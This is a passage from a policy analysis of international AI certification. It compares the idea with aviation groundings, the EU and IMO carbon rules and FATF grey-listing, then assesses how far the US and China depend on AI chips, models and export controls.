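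This is strong evidence that other countries can bind a leading power's product, but much weaker evidence for jurisdictional certification. Foreign regulators stopped trusting the FAA's verdict on one aircraft but kept accepting its certificates for other Boeing planes. Under the IAIO's rules, the remedy for a failing American regulator would be to decertify the United States. The equivalent in aviation would have been to refuse all American aircraft, and no major regulator went nearly that far.

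### Europe's carbon charge on foreign airlines

From January 2012 the EU required almost every airline using its airports to surrender emission permits for each entire flight, including the part over the ocean or another country. Airlines received most of their permits free, and the European Commission expected the scheme to add only a few euros to a typical ticket. US airlines sued, but the EU's highest court upheld the law in December 2011. By May 2012 nearly all large airlines, including the US ones, had reported their emissions as the law required, but ten Chinese and Indian carriers had not.

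Governments then overrode the companies. China had already barred its airlines in February from joining the scheme without permission, and Airbus's parent company complained that Beijing was holding up orders for its long-haul jets. More than 20 states met in Moscow and drew up a list of countermeasures. In November 2012 the Commission proposed exempting flights between Europe and the rest of the world for a year. Two weeks later President Obama signed a law that let the US transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. The EU later extended the exemption, and foreign airlines now pay mainly for flights within Europe. In return for Europe's retreat, ICAO agreed in 2013 to design a global scheme. It adopted one in 2016, but that scheme relies on offsets and has weaker requirements.

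By the simple leverage test, the United States and China should have complied, because access to Europe was worth far more to their airlines than the permits cost. Both refused. Their governments seem to have cared a great deal about avoiding a precedent for foreign taxation, and they could make enforcement less likely by threatening European exporters. India's refusal is harder to explain because it lacked their market power, but it acted as part of a large group that included both countries.

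A favourable court judgment did not save the scheme, which supports the earlier guess that politics would be a bigger obstacle to an AI trade ban than law.

### The IMO's net-zero vote

In April 2025 the IMO's members approved a "net-zero framework" for shipping, with 63 states in favour and 16 against. It set two tiers of targets for emissions from ships' fuel between 2028 and 2035. Ships that missed them would buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries decarbonise their shipping (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). Members were due to formally adopt the framework that October.

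Port states apply MARPOL to ships from every country, so the United States could not avoid the charge by staying out. It had to prevent the framework's adoption or deter other countries from enforcing it. Four members of the US cabinet declared their opposition in August in the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). On 10 October, according to S&P Global, three secretaries said that they were considering port fees, sanctions and competition investigations if the framework passed. The fees would have used American ports, which normally help to enforce IMO rules, to oppose one. President Trump added that the United States would not adhere to the framework "in any way, shape, or form".

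A week later Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year and won by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, Lloyd's List reported. According to MarineLink, China, Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea had all backed the carbon price in April, but China now voted for delay and the other four abstained.

It is uncertain how much of this the American threats caused. The motion would have failed if four of the yes votes had been no. But oil producers had their own reasons for wanting delay, and defeating the motion would not have secured adoption, which under MARPOL requires two-thirds of the parties voting. The change among large shipping nations between April and October is the best evidence that the threats worked, though it does not prove why any one government changed its position.

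The United States kept up the pressure from inside the IMO. In February 2026 a US transport official warned that the organisation's future was at risk if it adopted decisions without members' "explicit acceptance" (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO*, 2026). In March the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework (The National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). The framework survived the spring session unchanged, but the US State Department claimed a success and named Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Liberia and Panama among its partners (Schuler, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, 2026). Port inspections discipline states like Liberia and Panama, whose need for foreign ports may have made them readier to side with the United States. They may also have disliked the charge for commercial reasons.

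The adoption vote planned for 4 December 2026 did not take place. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that a working group had not produced an agreed text and that several delegations now argued that MARPOL's air-pollution rules could not include mandatory payments. Members instead approved a weaker outline as a basis for further talks. It would begin with a single set of targets and let shipping companies meet their obligations partly by investing in clean projects, possibly at a profit. By then, Carbon Brief again counted China among the original framework's supporters. The alternative needs approval in April 2027 and could replace the original in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. No carbon price can start before 2029, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UN shipping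 agency talks end without carbon price deal*.

The IMO has neither adopted the rule nor dropped it. This case differs slightly from the other two as a test because the United States blocked the rule's adoption, so nobody yet knows whether port states would have enforced it against American trade.

### Why the grounding held

| | 737 MAX | EU carbon charge | IMO net-zero framework |
|---|---|---|---|
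| Cost to the leading power | Very high for one company | Low | Disputed |
| Harm | Two crashes within five months | Gradual and spread worldwide | Gradual and spread worldwide |
| Shared interest | Strong, since Americans flew on the same planes | Weak on who should pay | Weak for the United States, stronger for China |
| Retaliation | None that stopped the groundings | Blocked orders and bans on compliance | Threats of port fees and sanctions |
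| Result | Product grounded worldwide | Flights beyond Europe exempted | Adoption postponed twice |

The cost to the regulators' own side explains the pattern better than the cost to the affected country. The grounding was probably the most expensive of the three measures for the affected country, yet it held, while a carbon charge of a few euros per ticket collapsed. Airlines could put other aircraft on many of their routes in 2019, whereas Airbus stood to lose very large orders over the carbon charge.

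The capacity to retaliate does not explain it alone either, because the United States had that capacity in 2019. Retaliating would have meant punishing other countries for refusing an aircraft that many Americans were also afraid to board. The crashes were visible to everyone within hours and put Americans at the same risk as foreigners, which is probably the main reason retaliation was unattractive. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the harm's visibility from the effect of the shared interest it created.

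A grounding also differs from the carbon measures because it needs no cooperation from the manufacturer's government. Each country keeps the plane on the ground itself. The carbon measures needed foreign companies to pay, and a government can forbid its companies to pay or punish the states that collect the money. The import condition resembles a grounding in this respect, but the standard behind it looks more like the carbon measures, because it would require the US or Chinese government to restrain its own developers.

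If an American or Chinese model caused obvious deaths abroad, other countries could probably block it within days, even without an IAIO, provided they could manage without the model. Certification is supposed to work before the first such accident, when the danger is still only predicted and the leading powers can most easily dismiss it. The IAIO's rules could let members suspend a single model while its home state kept its certificate. This would be easier than decertifying a leading power, but it would require members to judge products, which the design deliberately leaves to national regulators.

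## Certification in finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) judges the controls of whole jurisdictions, as the IAIO would, and publishes the names of those that fall far short. Its main list carries no trade ban, and most of the penalty comes from banks and investors that choose to deal less with a listed country. Finance therefore offers evidence of how much a bad rating can influence a state that no government has promised to punish.

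### From an evaluation to a list

FATF has 38 member countries and territories, including the United States, China and Russia, whose membership is suspended (FATF, 2026). Nine regional bodies apply its standards almost everywhere else. Officials from several countries evaluate each state. They grade its laws against each of FATF's 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They also visit the country and grade how well its system works on eleven "immediate outcomes", from "high" to "low". A country can do well on one set of grades and poorly on the other.

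Poor grades can lead to a review for listing. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, sets out the thresholds FATF used in its fourth round of evaluations, which began in 2014. A state qualified if any one of these was true:

- It had 20 or more ratings of "partially compliant" or "non-compliant".
- It had three or more such ratings on six core recommendations, which cover matters like making money laundering a crime, checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions.
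- It scored "low" or "moderate" on nine or more outcomes, with at least two "low".
- It scored "low" on six or more outcomes.

A FATF member could also nominate a state over specific risks. The state then had a year to fix the problems before FATF named it publicly. FATF gave priority to states with more than $5 billion in financial assets.

FATF has revised these rules for its fifth round. Since October 2024 it has given priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors exceed $10 billion. It normally leaves the least developed countries alone unless it decides they pose a significant risk. Without such a rule, poor countries would fill the list. FATF's president said assessors had rated 84 per cent of the outcomes they graded in the least developed countries "low", according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from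 Grey List*.

A country on FATF's "grey list" agrees to an action plan, which typically takes two to five years to complete. The "black list" contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks all states to apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar and to take stronger countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

### How banks supply the penalty

Many banks grow more cautious about customers in grey-listed countries, although FATF does not ask for extra checks on everyone there and discourages banks from dropping whole classes of customers. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the US Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, tells American institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their own policies. *FACT Sheets*, from the American campaign group FACT Coalition, calls the banks "unofficial market enforcers".

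Banks have a commercial reason to be cautious. TD Bank processed more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting it promptly, and paid about $3.1 billion in penalties, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). If a bank earned $100,000 a year from an account in a listed country, and proper checks would now cost it $150,000, it would close the account without any government telling it to.

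Each bank saves money by enforcing, which largely avoids the free-riding problem that the strong form of AI certification is meant to solve. AI customers have no such incentive. A company that stops using a cheap, capable model from an uncertified country loses a useful tool and gains nothing, unless a law makes it liable for the model's origin.

National law also shapes how the banks behave. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) stresses that American banks' binding duties come from domestic law and sanctions, not from FATF's lists. American regulators impose some of the largest fines, and banks worldwide need access to dollars. Much of the pressure behind FATF's ratings therefore comes from the United States, and other countries would struggle to use it against the United States.

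### What a listing costs

Economists disagree about how much grey-listing hurts. The highest of the main estimates that U4 reviews comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Kida and Paetzold. Using machine learning, they found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Foreign direct investment fell by 3 per cent of GDP and purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent. In an economy of $100 billion, capital inflows would drop by $7.6 billion, though national income need not fall by nearly as much.

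Collin and colleagues (2016) looked at payments instead and found that newly listed countries received about 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. Mariani and Nel (2022), writing shortly before FATF listed South Africa, studied listings from 2010 to 2022 and found no large economic effect. They saw no sign that capital inflows had shrunk in Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia. De Koker and colleagues (2023) found stronger reactions between 2000 and 2006, when FATF used harsher language, but they still found a negative effect on growth in later years.

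All these studies have trouble separating the effect of listing from the effect of the weaknesses that led to it. Investors may have avoided a badly policed banking system years before FATF named the country. Comparing states just above and below FATF's thresholds would isolate the effect of listing much better, if there were enough of them, because a state with 20 poor legal ratings qualified for review while an otherwise similar state with 19 might not have. For now, the evidence supports only a rough estimate of lost inflows, between very little and several per cent of GDP.

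The case that listing changes laws is stronger. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) concluded that the grey list strongly drives policy change because banks respond to it by moving money away from countries that do not comply. She tested this by tracking how much each country's banks owed to foreign banks. By June 2023, FATF had publicly identified 98 jurisdictions, and 72 of them had since made the reforms it required.

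FATF decides what counts as enough reform, and the improvement does not always last. Uganda left the list in 2017 and was back on it in 2020. After FATF listed Mauritius in 2020, the country went beyond passing laws by punishing firms for breaches and setting up a compulsory register of each company's real owners. FATF's inspectors approved, and Mauritius came off the list in 2021.

Iran has resisted far heavier pressure. In October 2026, despite the countermeasures, FATF was still calling on it to criminalize terrorist financing, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). The leverage test explains this fairly well. Iran supports armed groups abroad, so its government would lose a great deal by complying, and American sanctions had already cut most of the banking ties that FATF's members could threaten.

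### The American ownership register

Company registers were also the main American weakness. A criminal can hide money behind a company if nobody records its "beneficial owner", the person who ultimately owns or controls it. In FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), the assessors found "serious gaps" in the law that kept the authorities from getting this information in time. They rated American results on ownership transparency "low", but FATF did not list the United States.

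In January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. FinCEN began collecting the reports in January 2024. That year FATF raised the American rating on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, by two grades (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024).

The Treasury then removed most of what FATF had rewarded. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, though about 15 million of them had already filed reports, and stopped requiring foreign companies to name their American owners. FATF's assessors visited a year later. In August 2026, before FATF adopted their report, FinCEN made the exemptions permanent and announced that it would delete the data it held on Americans. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece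 that quotes both the rule and the evaluation, says FinCEN gave privacy, information security and public trust as its reasons.

| | 2016 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners reported to FinCEN | None | Those of most small companies | Non-American owners of foreign companies |
| Recommendation 24 | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
| Results on ownership transparency | Low | No new rating | Low |

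FATF published the new evaluation on 1 December 2026. The assessors estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would now have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover. They also gave the United States a "low" for supervising businesses outside finance, because lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive duty to guard against money laundering. FATF had tightened Recommendation 24 in 2022, which may explain part of the fall since 2024, but the assessors also criticised the exemptions.

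The rest of the report was favourable. The United States scored "high" or "substantial" on nine of the eleven outcomes and was compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 recommendations. FATF put the country under "enhanced follow-up", which means closer reporting and is separate from the grey list. It also gave the United States three years to complete a list of reforms, including ending the exemption for American owners. When FATF adopted the report, the Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system.

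### Immunity or slow influence

The United States was far below FATF's fourth-round limits for listing, with ten poor legal ratings against a limit of 20 and two poor outcomes against a limit of nine. The lack of a penalty therefore does not prove that FATF spared it because of its power. Ownership transparency is not one of the six core recommendations, so any state can do very badly on it and stay off the list if it does well elsewhere. The published totals give no reason to think that a smaller country with the same ratings would have fared worse, though FATF has since revised its procedures.

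FATF may well have had some influence on the United States between 2016 and 2024. Congress fixed the fault that the assessors had criticised even though the country faced no realistic threat of listing, and the leverage test alone cannot explain that. But senators had introduced similar bills since 2008, and American investigators had wanted the information for their own cases. FATF's criticism probably did more to help the law's supporters than to frighten its opponents.

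The reversal is better evidence of how binding the regime is. The US government dropped the domestic register even though FATF had said in 2024 that its next evaluation would cover American progress, and then accepted the worse rating that followed. A register requires some paperwork and reduces privacy somewhat, so it is closer to the light reporting duty in the earlier leverage example than to a limit on frontier training. The United States still gave it up because it did not expect other countries to impose a serious loss. FATF may have influenced American law, but it could not stop a new administration from undoing the change.

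Mauritius needed a register of beneficial owners as part of getting off the grey list. The Basel Institute on Governance compared the action plans of listed African states in 2022 and found that such registers were among the common requirements. The United States faces a similar demand but is not on the list. The formal rules can explain this difference, since Mauritius had more faults overall, but it still gives Mauritius a much stronger reason than the United States to keep its register.

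### Whether the ratings are fair

Even-handed rules could still produce unfair lists if assessors graded powerful countries generously. In *Biases in National AML [anti-money laundering] Risk Assessments*, Littrell (2021) argues that they do. Littrell, who worked at the Central Bank of The Bahamas but wrote in a personal capacity, turned FATF's grades into numbers and ranked the 106 jurisdictions evaluated by April 2021, once for legal compliance and once for effectiveness, with 1 as the best rank.

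| | Legal compliance | Effectiveness | Grey list in early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 4 | No |
| New Zealand | 72 | 6 | No |
| Cayman Islands | 4 | 74 | Yes |
| Mauritius | 10 | 82 | Yes |
| Iceland | 10 | 78 | No, removed in October 2020 |

Littrell found it hard to believe that the United States could rank 77th for its laws and fourth for effectiveness. Australia and Canada also ranked higher for effectiveness than for their laws, while small islands showed the opposite pattern. He suspects that effectiveness grades leave more room for opinion, since legal grades follow detailed standards. None of the 19 jurisdictions then on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list was a FATF member.

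He then ran regressions on the 61 jurisdictions with white or black majorities. Among countries with similar income, economic size and legal compliance, those with black majorities ranked about 22 places worse on effectiveness, and small islands about 20 places worse. A black majority made no clear difference to legal compliance.

These results are a reason to examine the grades, but they do not prove bias. Littrell concedes that a critic could fairly accuse him of data torture for putting six variables into so small a sample. He also has no direct measure of how well each country stops laundering, so his regressions cannot distinguish a biased grade from an accurate one. He suggests that much of the dirty money must be in rich countries too, because American firms control 57 per cent of the assets held by the world's 500 largest fund managers. That may well be so, but the amount of money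 in a country is weak evidence of how well its police and regulators work.

His own regressions also only weakly support the claim that the assessors favoured the United States. Being one of four former British colonies (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) improved a country's effectiveness rank by 16 to 18 places, but the result was not statistically significant. With only four such countries, the method could easily have missed a real advantage. However, the same assessors had ranked those countries' laws near the bottom, which counts against favouritism.

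An ordinary explanation for the American gap is that the United States enforces flawed laws vigorously. Between 2021 and 2025 it convicted 6,441 individuals of money laundering and recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets, ABC Color reports. These totals are impressive partly because the country is large. The convictions amount to about four a year per million people, a rate an island of 100,000 would match with two convictions in five years. Assessors might see two convictions as a sign of neglect, especially if the island has a big offshore banking industry. Small states may therefore find it harder to demonstrate effective enforcement, even when nobody intends to treat them unfairly.

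The latest evaluations also suggest that FATF does not simply defer to Washington. FATF moved Canada from enhanced to regular follow-up in 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s AML Report Card* (2026), but kept the United States under enhanced follow-up, which is stricter.

### Rich states on the list

Wealth and diplomatic influence have not kept other countries off the grey list. FATF listed Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021, the United Arab Emirates in 2022 and South Africa in 2023. Turkey and South Africa are FATF members and belong to the G20 group of large economies. All four have since come off the list, South Africa only in October 2025, as Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency* (2025) reports.

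More rich jurisdictions later joined the list. In February 2026 it contained 22 jurisdictions, including Monaco, Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). The US Treasury noted that Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina replaced Algeria and Namibia in June. The four removals in October left 18 jurisdictions, none of which is a FATF member.

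The objection to certification therefore fits better if it concerns dependence, since such regimes do not bind only poor countries. The Emirates are rich because they are a centre for trade and finance, and their banks need accounts with foreign banks to move dollars and euros. Turkey needs foreign capital. A bad rating threatens both countries' access to finance they could not easily replace. The United States is less exposed because it issues the main currency that the others need for payments.

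FATF has never put the United States or China on the grey list, but two countries are too few to show whether their power or their evaluation ratings kept them off. Russia's case is also hard to interpret, since FATF suspended its membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not list it. FATF's plenary decides by consensus, which makes it hard to list any state with determined allies among the members. A better test will come when the three-year deadline for the United States passes, if the exemption for American owners is still in force.

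## Who depends on whom in AI

Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the country had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, the large groups of linked processors that train and run AI models. China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in supercomputing, had very little.

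Ownership is similarly concentrated. At the end of 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put China's share at around 11 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the older figure of 15 per cent, which counts chips by location and performance rather than by owner and electric power.

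The leading models also come from the United States and China. The two countries account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg made in August 2026 from Epoch's database of notable models. The database is selective, so it is a poor guide to other countries' small shares, but the gap between them and the two leaders is very wide.

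These shares measure capacity rather than dependence. A country with no frontier developer is not badly exposed if its companies can easily switch between foreign models.

### Eighteen days without two models

In June 2026 users around the world suddenly lost access to two American models. On Friday 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not mention American users, but they lost access too because Anthropic shut both models down for everyone.

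The Commerce Department dropped the requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic sold Fable 5 to developers and subscribers but offered Mythos 5 only to selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

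This was an easy test of dependence. Fable 5 had gone on sale only days earlier, so few businesses can have come to rely on it, and most could return to what they had used the week before. Mythos 5's users may have found the loss harder to manage, since their version lacked some of the usual safeguards. But 18 days is too short to tell how well anyone would cope with a lasting ban, and a ban on every American model would be far more disruptive than the loss of two.

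The episode is more informative about who controls access. A letter sent on a Friday afternoon cut off access worldwide the same day. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, but British users lost access too. Under certification, a state with a competent regulator would at least have some claim to continued access.

The episode also exposed weaknesses in applying the export condition to models. The American government relied on its export-control law, but a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser notes that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on American servers. One of Anthropic's customers sued within two weeks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new American rule on chips, issued in November, also removed a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.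 A government that wanted to withhold models from uncertified states might therefore need a new law. It could block users by location, which is easier to check than nationality, though users can disguise their location too.

### Chips for everyone else

American control over chips is better established. Before November 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to companies with Chinese parents anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. The department said there was a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The rule also creates a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an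 exception for certain preapproved companies. American companies can still send chips to their own operations in the five countries without a licence if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule also covers computing power that companies rent. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose parent is in China or another restricted country. If the data centre refuses to identify its customers, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the computing-power threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a tiny fraction of the world's total, which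 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) estimates at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. It is also close to the 1,000 chips at which Trager and colleagues would have required a data centre to hold a licence.

This is the closest thing in force to the export condition. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports from them or blacklisting companies. A state's access to American chips, and perhaps to the American market, therefore depends partly on how well it polices AI hardware. But as in aviation, the United States sets the standard, judges the others and issues the penalties. Its standard covers who may use the chips and does not limit how anyone trains a model with them.

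Malaysia may already have responded to this pressure. The Vanguard USA reports that about a week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The timing suggests that Malaysia hoped to avoid tighter controls, though governments have other reasons to track how much electricity data centres use. The United States still added Malaysia to the list.

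An importer might buy from China instead, but the United States discourages this too. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A company that replaces lost Nvidia chips with Huawei's could therefore face penalties. In the leverage test, that risk lowers s, the share of lost trade that a state can replace, even if Huawei's ability to make chips doesn't change.

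### What the United States could lose

The United States could do without foreign models more easily than any other country, and withholding foreign AI services would barely affect it. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and American companies build models that match or beat foreign ones.

The United States has more to lose in foreign sales. Suppose an American developer earned 40 per cent of its revenue abroad, half of it in countries that would enforce a ban. It would lose a fifth of its revenue at first, which would hurt a company that was borrowing heavily to build data centres. But the ban would free the chips that had been serving those customers. Unlike a car maker with an idle factory, the developer could use them for customers elsewhere while demand for computing power keeps growing, so the lasting loss might be much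 less than a fifth.

Nvidia's experience in China suggests that the American government will sacrifice a leading company's foreign sales to hold back a rival. Nvidia said in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market, and that this had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). American export controls played a large part in this, and the government kept tightening them. It is therefore unlikely to restrain its own frontier developers to protect similar sales.

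The American position is much weaker in hardware. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest circuits. Nobody could replace either company within a few years. If Taiwan stopped supplying American companies, the United States would keep the chips it already has, which amount to most of the world's stock, but its data centres could hardly grow, and that loss would be far greater than the price of the missing chips.

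The export condition could hurt the United States more than any import ban if the states that make the hardware took part, but q, the chance that they would enforce it, is in doubt. Taiwan relies on American arms and support against China, so it would be taking an enormous risk by cutting off the United States. The Netherlands has less to fear, but the United States benefits from ASML's machines mainly through chips made in Taiwan, so a Dutch ban would work slowly unless other states joined it.

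China has already shown that foreign pressure on supplies can change American policy. In a truce agreed in October 2025, China paused its export controls on rare earths, metals required for many electronic and military products, and the United States halved one set of tariffs, from 20 to 10 per cent. Tobin Marcus, a strategist at Wolfe Research, credited China's grip on rare earths and its refusal to buy American soybeans, according to Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*. After the talks, the United States also suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, according to Swanson (2025), *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*.

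This makes it hard to argue that the United States is immune to trade pressure, even over its technology controls. But suspending a rule and cutting a tariff are much smaller concessions than limiting its own frontier developers. The pressure also came from China, the other leading AI power, which could withstand American retaliation and would be unlikely to use its rare earths to enforce a standard it had not accepted itself.

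### What China could lose

China, like the United States, builds its own AI models, but like most other countries it depends on foreign chips. It has a huge home market and strong developers, several of which release open-weight models that anyone can download. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that DeepSeek, one of these developers, produced highly competitive models despite American chip controls by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. China could therefore do without American models. An import ban on its AI would also do it fairly little harm, because its developers earn nothing directly when a foreign company downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines.

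If certified states widened the import condition to refuse every product made with uncertified AI, China could lose far more than the United States would. China exports more manufactured goods than any other country, and its engineers will increasingly use Chinese models to design them. But the certified states would have to give up a large share of the phones, batteries and machinery they buy, and few governments would do that over the software used to design them.

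China is weakest in chips. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while Huawei supplies a small but growing share. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many of its chips into one system for training large models. Linking more chips can make up for weaker ones, but it uses more electricity and equipment.

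Chinese buyers have worked hard to get American chips, which is the best sign that domestic ones are not yet good or plentiful enough. Chatham House says smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets. Other buyers rented American chips in foreign data centres, a practice the November rule is meant to stop. Chatham House still doubts that chips are a lasting chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. That persuasively explains why controls have not stopped Chinese AI, but it is a weaker reason to think that China doesn't need the chips, since a developer with better algorithms could do even more with additional hardware.

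By the definition used here, China is a dependent state in hardware. The export condition should still influence it less than other dependent states, because China has already lost most of the trade that the condition would threaten.

### A penalty that China already pays

The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. A year later it widened both restrictions, apparently in part to match those of Japan and the Netherlands, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

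A threat gives a state a reason to comply only if refusing would leave it worse off. If the state can't buy the chips whether or not it complies, the ban doesn't affect its decision. In the leverage test, V should therefore count only existing trade that would stop if the state refused. A ban covering only what China already can't buy would leave V close to zero, however badly China wanted the chips.

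The certificate could still work as a reward if it brought the lost chips back, but Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary and probably not sufficient for buying them. Suppose the missing chips would be worth $40 billion a year to China, after allowing for Huawei's substitutes, and that a reporting duty would cost it $20 billion, as in the earlier example of a leading power. China would then gain by complying only if the certificate gave it a better than even chance of getting the chips. With a one-in-ten chance, the expected reward would be $4 billion, and China would refuse.

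China has good reason to see a much lower chance that regulating AI well would gain it access to American chips. American policy on chips has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration then allowed more sales of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, with a 25 per cent tariff, before tightening the controls again in November 2026. That week President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Nothing in this record ties China's access to how well it regulates AI.

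Making the certificate sufficient for buying chips would solve the problem in theory, but the United States would then have to sell the best chips to China, its main rival, as soon as China passed an audit. The export controls are meant to slow China down, so the United States would probably agree only if the standard itself limited what China could do with the chips.

Some of the threat remains, because China could again lose whatever it gains from each relaxed or suspended rule. After the November controls, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and hold off on reimposing its controls on rare earths, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. If she is right, China still has something to lose. But China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures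 that same week, and its suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to return in late November unless China extended the suspension. Both governments are using their remaining leverage in their own trade dispute, and each would have to hold some of it back for certification to benefit.

### Two groups of suppliers

The United States and China are also competing to supply everyone else. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of allies that want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to finished chips. Its founding declaration is not binding.

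Europe was slow to join Pax Silica. As of March 2026, EU governments had recently rejected the European Commission's request to open talks, though Sweden and Greece had signed on their own, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026). The Netherlands had attended the first summit without signing. The EU joined on 25 June, according to infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* (2026), which calls Europe a technological periphery of Washington. Anthropic's two models were still offline that day, but the shutdown evidently did not deter the EU, perhaps because the decision was already well advanced or because Europe had no better supplier.

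Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to protect sensitive technologies and to cooperate against theft and smuggling, VOA (2026) reports. The US State Department said it expected five working groups, on subjects including supply chains, security and "pro-innovation policy frameworks", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). None of the five is meant to set a minimum standard for national AI regulation. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

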